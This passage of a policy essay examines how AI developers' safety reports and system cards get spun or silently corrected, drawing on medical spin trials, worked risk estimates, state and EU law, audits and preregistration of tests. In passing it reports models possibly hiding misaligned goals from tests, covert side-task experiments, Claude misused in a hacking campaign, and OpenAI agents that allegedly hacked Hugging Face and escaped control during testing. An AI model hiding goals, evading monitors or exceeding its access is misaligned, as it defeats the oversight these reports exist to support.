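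The article's supplement includes tests of the model's safety and its resistance to jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around its safeguards). It also gives results on newer competitions, which help show that the model had not simply memorised answers from its training data.

The preprint's central claim, made in its abstract, is that R1-Zero "naturally emerges with" powerful reasoning behaviours through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly, though DeepSeek says it did not include such answers on purpose. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened behaviours the base model had already learned, a possibility the abstract does not mention.

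A new disclosure can also mislead. The $294,000 covers only the step from the base model to R1, and the base model had cost about $6 million. An article that gave $294,000 as the cost of building R1 would understate it by a factor of about 20.

Peer review did not settle every question. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the study, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". But he thinks it is too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside its models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* argued after publication that the study still lacked adequate data transparency and safety testing.

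The changes also reached readers of the preprint late, because DeepSeek did not replace it until 4 January 2026, three and a half months after the article appeared. By default, arXiv now shows the revised text, so someone who follows a link from early 2025 may not find the wording that was cited. But arXiv keeps and dates the old version, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

### Corrected data and unchanged claims

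Other AI papers have corrected their evidence without changing their conclusions. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* dropped some puzzles but kept its broad conclusion, so a coder would have recorded weaker evidence and an unchanged claim. A revision can also update the results but not the abstract, as seems to have happened with the median gap in *Frontier Lag*.

No study appears to have measured how often AI researchers strengthen or soften their claims between arXiv versions. The nearest work may be Tan and Lee's *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (2014), which collected revised sentences from arXiv papers so that people could judge which version made the stronger statement. It was designed for studying the strength of statements in general, and it predates today's language models. The examples here therefore can't show whether revisions usually make AI papers more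 accurate.

### Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 allow a similar comparison for risk reports, which do not go through journals. Anthropic argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It gave METR a draft on 11 February 2026, received METR's comments on 25 February and sent a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each version and expected that Anthropic would update the public report to match the content of the second.

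The reviews show which objections METR dropped, but seldom how Anthropic changed the text. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and it raised the grade of only one of the 15 claims it graded.

That claim was that models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic's first argument for it focused on reinforcement learning as the source of such goals, and METR pointed out that they could also arise in other stages of training. In March, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree". It quoted the claim in the same words both times, so its view of the argument had improved while the claim stayed the same.

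In its other significant objection, METR asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a form that a test could prove wrong. METR withdrew this objection too, but Anthropic had apparently dealt with only part of the problem, because in March METR still complained of "a relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the long tasks the model could perform.

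Anthropic did not change some of the claims METR disputed most. Both reviews quote its statement that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from its tests. METR was uncertain about this in both February and March, partly because it expected the model to recognise artificial test scenarios. Both also quote the claim that "0 of 16" surveyed staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, which METR said somewhat overstated the results. Anthropic could have fixed this with a short clause about the follow-up conversations. It had only six days to revise the report after METR's comments, but it answered several harder objections in that time.

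A comparison of the two versions would not reveal one known error. Anthropic had tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. In its March review, METR still cites private correspondence for this. The error made the model look more dangerous, so Anthropic had little reason to hide it. METR became slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

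METR also changed its own wording. In February it wrote that the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "are significant enough" that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong reassurance about the newer one. In March it wrote "plausibly significant enough", which a coder would mark as qualified. METR doesn't explain the change. It says it rephrased one point on this subject during Anthropic's check before publication, to limit how much confidential information it revealed, so readers can't be sure that the new word reflects a change of mind.

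### A corrected figure for an AI-run cyberattack

Developers sometimes correct a public claim within a day. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. It said the AI had made "thousands of requests per second", a speed human hackers could not match. The next day, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a dated note giving both versions.

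If "multiple" means fewer than ten, the correction lowered the rate at least a hundredfold. Anthropic nevertheless kept the conclusion that human hackers could not match the speed, so a coder would record weaker data and an unchanged claim. Hackers have long used ordinary scripts to send requests much faster than several per second, though nobody can type them that fast. The corrected rate is therefore weak evidence that AI gave the attackers a speed that hackers lacked before. The announcement's larger claim, that Claude did most of the work, did not depend on the rate.

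Anthropic's note is a good example for other corrections because readers can see exactly what was wrong. But the note could not correct articles that had already repeated the first figure.

### Why system cards are harder to compare

A developer can replace a system card or launch post at the same web address without telling anyone. A rival's score in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post changed twice within a day, and readers know this only because Fortune had saved copies. Without a change log, a coder has to rely on saved copies and may miss any edit made between them. A card with no recorded corrections may have had no errors, or its developer may have fixed them silently. As a result, a company that logs every correction can look more careless than one that logs none.

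Some corrections appear only in a later document. Google DeepMind, for instance, later recalculated its AI research score to allow several attempts. A coder who compares only successive versions of one card would miss such a correction. Comparing the cards of two different models is no substitute, because a claim may be weaker in the second card either because the developer has become more careful or because the new model is different.

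Developers also replace models faster than journals correct papers. The trials in Bai's sample took a median of 186 days to go from preprint to journal publication. With the same delay, a correction to the system card for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, would have appeared in August. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so many customers would have had little reason to read it. The correction would still matter to anyone judging the newer models, because developers often reuse tests and arguments.

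A useful change log would list the date, the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and whether the data changed. Developers could publish one without revealing anything dangerous, since the old wording was already public.

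## How distorted reports affect judgments about safety

To test whether spin misleads readers, medical researchers have shown people the same study written up with and without it.

### Experiments on doctors and patients

Boutron and colleagues ran the SPIIN trial, reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They chose cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit but the abstract's conclusion contained spin, and wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, most of them experienced in running trials, to read an abstract of one kind or the other. The clinicians did not know what the experiment was testing. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives their average answers on a scale from 0 to 10:

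| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 (p = 0.03) |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 (p = 0.034) |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 (p = 0.029) |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 (p = 0.18) |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 (p = 0.061) |

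For the first question, which was the primary outcome, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so spin may have raised the clinicians' ratings very little or by more than a point. Even with spin, they thought on average that the treatment probably wouldn't help patients. They also rated the spun studies as less rigorous, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem, but on average they still gave the treatment a higher score. The last two differences were not statistically significant, though the trial could have missed real effects of that size.

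Spin seems to affect the public more than experts. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) showed patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies. Spin raised their ratings of benefit by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for large randomised trials. These effects are two to three times the one in SPIIN, but readers' expertise may not explain the whole gap, because SPIIN used abstracts rather than news stories.

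One trial found no such effect. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) had 567 Japanese primary care doctors judge how valid an abstract's conclusion was. Overstated conclusions did not mislead the doctors as long as the abstract properly reported the primary outcome, which the researchers had added wherever the original lacked it. Only about one in nine of the invited doctors replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen readers of research. Still, the result suggests that printing the main result next to the claim would be an easy remedy for AI reports. For example, a launch post that gave a model's score with one attempt beside its score with five would let readers check the headline themselves.

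### Language models as readers

People increasingly ask chatbots to read long documents for them. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 22 language models the SPIIN team's abstracts, 30 with spin and 30 without, and asked them the same five questions. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by 3.38 points on average, nearly five times its effect on the clinicians.

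Part of that gap may come from how the researchers rewrote the abstracts. One of the neutral versions concludes that the treatment "was not more effective" than its comparator. A model that relies on the stated conclusion will correctly give this version a low score but give the spun version a high one, and both scores widen the gap. The clinicians may have paid less attention to the conclusion in either version.

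When asked to look for spin, the models labelled 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% right. But when asked only about benefit, even the models that were good at spotting spin were swayed by it more than the clinicians were. Yun and colleagues therefore tried other prompts, and repeated the test on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions.

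| Prompt | Effect of spin, SPIIN abstracts | Effect of spin, other fields |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| A correct label stating whether the abstract has spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| The model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Look for spin first, then answer | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than for SPIIN |

When the models looked for spin first, its effect on the SPIIN abstracts fell by about two thirds. On the second set, their own labels did not help, perhaps because the labels were less accurate there. The models also carried spin into their summaries for lay readers. Other models that read only those summaries rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin.

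Neither SPIIN nor the language-model study tested readers of system cards. Those readers judge how dangerous a product is, not how well a drug works, and may already distrust the company that wrote the card. The models in the second study are also old. These experiments make it plausible that spin in system cards misleads people, but they give no basis for estimating by how much.

### What spin does to an estimate of risk

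A worked example shows how much could be at stake. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous. Developers correctly report 90% of the safe models as safe, and they wrongly report 10% of the dangerous ones as safe. After a report that a model is safe, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

Now suppose that spin raises the share of dangerous models reported as safe from 10% to 60%. The risk after the same report is

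0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14.3%

A reader who trusts the report still believes the risk is 2.7%, because the report looks the same to them. A regulator that required extra safeguards whenever the risk was above 10% would wrongly let these models through without them.

A reader who knows about the spin will put the risk at 14.3%, not much below the 20% they started with, so the report is nearly useless to them. Spin also hurts honest developers. If half of all developers spin their reports and readers can't tell which, a report from any of them that a model is safe still leaves a risk of about 8.9%. An honest developer then gets much less trust for its careful testing than it should.

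Real readers probably fall somewhere between the trusting reader and the informed reader. The clinicians in SPIIN did not believe everything they read, and many readers of system cards know that the developer wants to release the model.

### Discounted warnings

Distrust has a cost of its own when a warning is true. In the same example, suppose developers report danger for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A warning then means a 69% chance that the model is dangerous:

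0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

A reader who thinks that alarming claims are marketing, and that developers issue them for half of all safe models, would take the same warning to mean only a 31% chance that the model is dangerous. If the reader is wrong about the developers, that estimate is less than half of what it should be, and a reader who acts only on risks above 50% would do nothing.

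People do make this kind of discount, as when sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview. No study appears to have measured how common this is or whether it has delayed a response to a real danger. The Japanese trial offers a loose parallel, because the doctors in it who had led clinical research were harder to convince. The figures below are the shares of doctors who rated a conclusion's validity below five out of ten, calculated from the counts that Tsujimoto and colleagues published.

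| Doctors | Overstated conclusion | Accurate conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 67% | 50% |
| Had not | 49% | 40% |

The researchers were 18 percentage points more likely than other doctors to reject an overstated conclusion, but also 10 points more likely to reject an accurate one, so much of their advantage came from general suspicion. Someone who has learned to distrust AI companies may likewise dismiss more of the true warnings as well as more of the exaggerated ones.

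A warning is harder to dismiss as advertising if the developer gives something up by acting on it. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although exclusivity can also make a product more desirable.

### Who relies on the reports

The best-documented decisions based on capability reports are those of the developers themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, is a more disputed case. Fortune (2026) reports that the model reached OpenAI's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework ties that level to safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that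 OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, and accused it of breaking California's SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model, which stated that a high cybersecurity rating does not by itself require the extra safeguards. The same report contained both the alarming result and the reading of the rules that allowed OpenAI to release the model anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always read its framework that way, but they could have if it had published a clearer one before the test.

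The influence on governments is harder to trace. California's lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that a state policy report and testimony at hearings "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk. They named no system card, so the bill's text doesn't show whether spin influenced them. Stanford HAI asserts that officials and funders already make high-stakes decisions based on questionable readings of benchmarks, but its summary of the problem gives no example.

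Medicine has little evidence on how spin affects decisions either. Only one of the 35 studies that Chiu and colleagues reviewed dealt with this, by comparing published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Articles on three trials contained spin, and the FDA had judged the results of all three questionable or negative. The FDA can make such judgments because it examines the trial data itself, but an official who sees only an AI developer's summary can't judge the results independently.

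Forecasters have made mistakes about AI, but nobody has traced them to spin. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about the Active Site laboratory trial. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, both with AI models and without them. Inflated reports about AI could not explain the overestimate for novices without AI, so the forecasters had at least partly misjudged how hard the laboratory work was.

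Insurers need to know whether a developer's safeguards work before they can price a policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists insurers among the groups that need a reliable way to verify safety claims, and urges governments to settle insurers' requests about exclusions for AI risks. Those requests show that the insurance industry is worried about AI in general, but they are not evidence that an insurer has ever refused or underpriced a policy because of a system card.

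Journalists have repeated misleading comparisons. For example, many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's puzzle score with its predecessor's, although the two scores came from different test software. Trials of health news suggest that misleading stories can change what the public believes, but no one seems to have tested this with stories about AI.

### What the law requires

California and New York both require developers to publish safety information and forbid some misleading statements about it. The European Union relies more on disclosure to regulators.

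| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models, with enforcement a year later |
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same | A summary of training data |
| Misleading public statements about safety | Forbidden if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The same | No specific ban |
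| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | The European Commission |

The text of SB 53 published by AGORA defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk therefore does not cover an inflated coding score in a launch post, which falls under general consumer law. A company could break the law by exaggerating a catastrophic risk to promote its product or by playing the risk down.

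SB 53 exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely believes an unreasonable claim has no defence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of the largest models must also obey the ban, but SB 53 sets no fine for them.

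New York's legislature amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, identifies two relevant differences. New York's fines rise to as much as $3 million for repeat violations, and a new state office can write detailed rules. The office could, for example, specify what a summary of a risk assessment must contain. California's law gives no agency such broad power. New York's amended act also allows reasonable statements made in good faith, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. DWT warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

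The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and keep technical documentation for the Commission. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to send the Commission a report on each such model and to publish a summary if needed to manage the risks. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company that gives it misleading answers. A misleading public system card could still break the EU's general rules against deceptive marketing.

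Such bans may also make developers say less. A company risks a penalty for a misleading statement but not for omitting one that the law does not require, so its lawyers may prefer a vague hedge to a testable claim. The required summaries limit this, but SB 53 does not say how detailed they must be.

### Who can check a safety claim

A ban on misleading statements has little force unless someone can check them against the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose their evidence and lets the state verify it. So far, disclosure is better developed than verification. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but SB 53 gives it no power to run its own tests. The report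 accepts that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. An investigator who obtained the full version could compare it with the published one, as METR did for Anthropic's August risk report. In that case, the private version contained a doubt that the public one left out. The law also protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report violations.

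California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has begun to use his office's existing powers. Hirst and Hossain report plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. In September 2026 the office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

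California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that the state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, and alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

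These are allegations, and a prosecutor has reasons to put a case strongly in a press release. The suit also focuses more on how OpenAI tested its models than on how it described them. But if the court rules on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, it may have to decide how far a company's safety statements can depart from what its staff knew.

Private auditors could check more claims than a prosecutor can. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can rarely tell from public documents whether a company "softened or withheld" bad results, and they propose four levels of audit. The best current practice reaches the first level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, and the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic have unusually good access, but by this standard even they must take some things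 on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. That rule would suit METR's agreement that a risk was low because the models were not yet capable enough.

### Registering tests in advance

An auditor can check a claim more easily if the developer registers the test before seeing any results, by recording which test will count, how it will run the model and what score would indicate danger. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, already gives developers credit for doing part of this.

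The benefit can be large. Suppose a developer runs nine tests for a dangerous ability, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of a reassuring result on each. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them is reassuring is

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61%

As in the earlier example, a developer that built its summary around the test with the most reassuring result would therefore report about 60% of dangerous models as safe, without changing any scores. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower. If the developer had to name the decisive test in advance, the figure would fall back to 10%.

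Registering failing scores before testing would take time just when the developer wants to launch, but developers reuse many tests, so they could set most of these scores once and keep them for several models. Outdated tests are a bigger problem. A score that would have been worrying in 2025 may be routine a year later, so a rigid rule could hold back a harmless model. Staff who fear this might register scores that no model could reach. Anthropic set such a threshold in its 2025 uplift trial, though apparently by accident. Developers would need to be free to change a registered score before testing, as long as they gave the reason. They would also need to be free to report dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

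Secrecy is easier to manage. A public registration would tell competitors that a model was coming and what its developer was worried about. The developer could instead deposit the document with an outside evaluator, or publish only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It would release the document after the launch, and anyone could check it against the hash. A developer using a hash could still register several versions and reveal the most convenient one, so it would have to publish a single hash for each model. It could also run the tests before registering, which only someone with access to the company's records could detect.

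The few tests that decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards are a better place to start registration than the full list of benchmarks. A mistake in those tests affects people who never chose to use the model, and they are where the developer has the most to gain from interpreting the results in its own favor. Registering everything would be excessive, since a launch post may list dozens of benchmarks and a buyer misled by one of them can try the product and switch to another. Developers could begin registering the safeguard tests without waiting for a new law.
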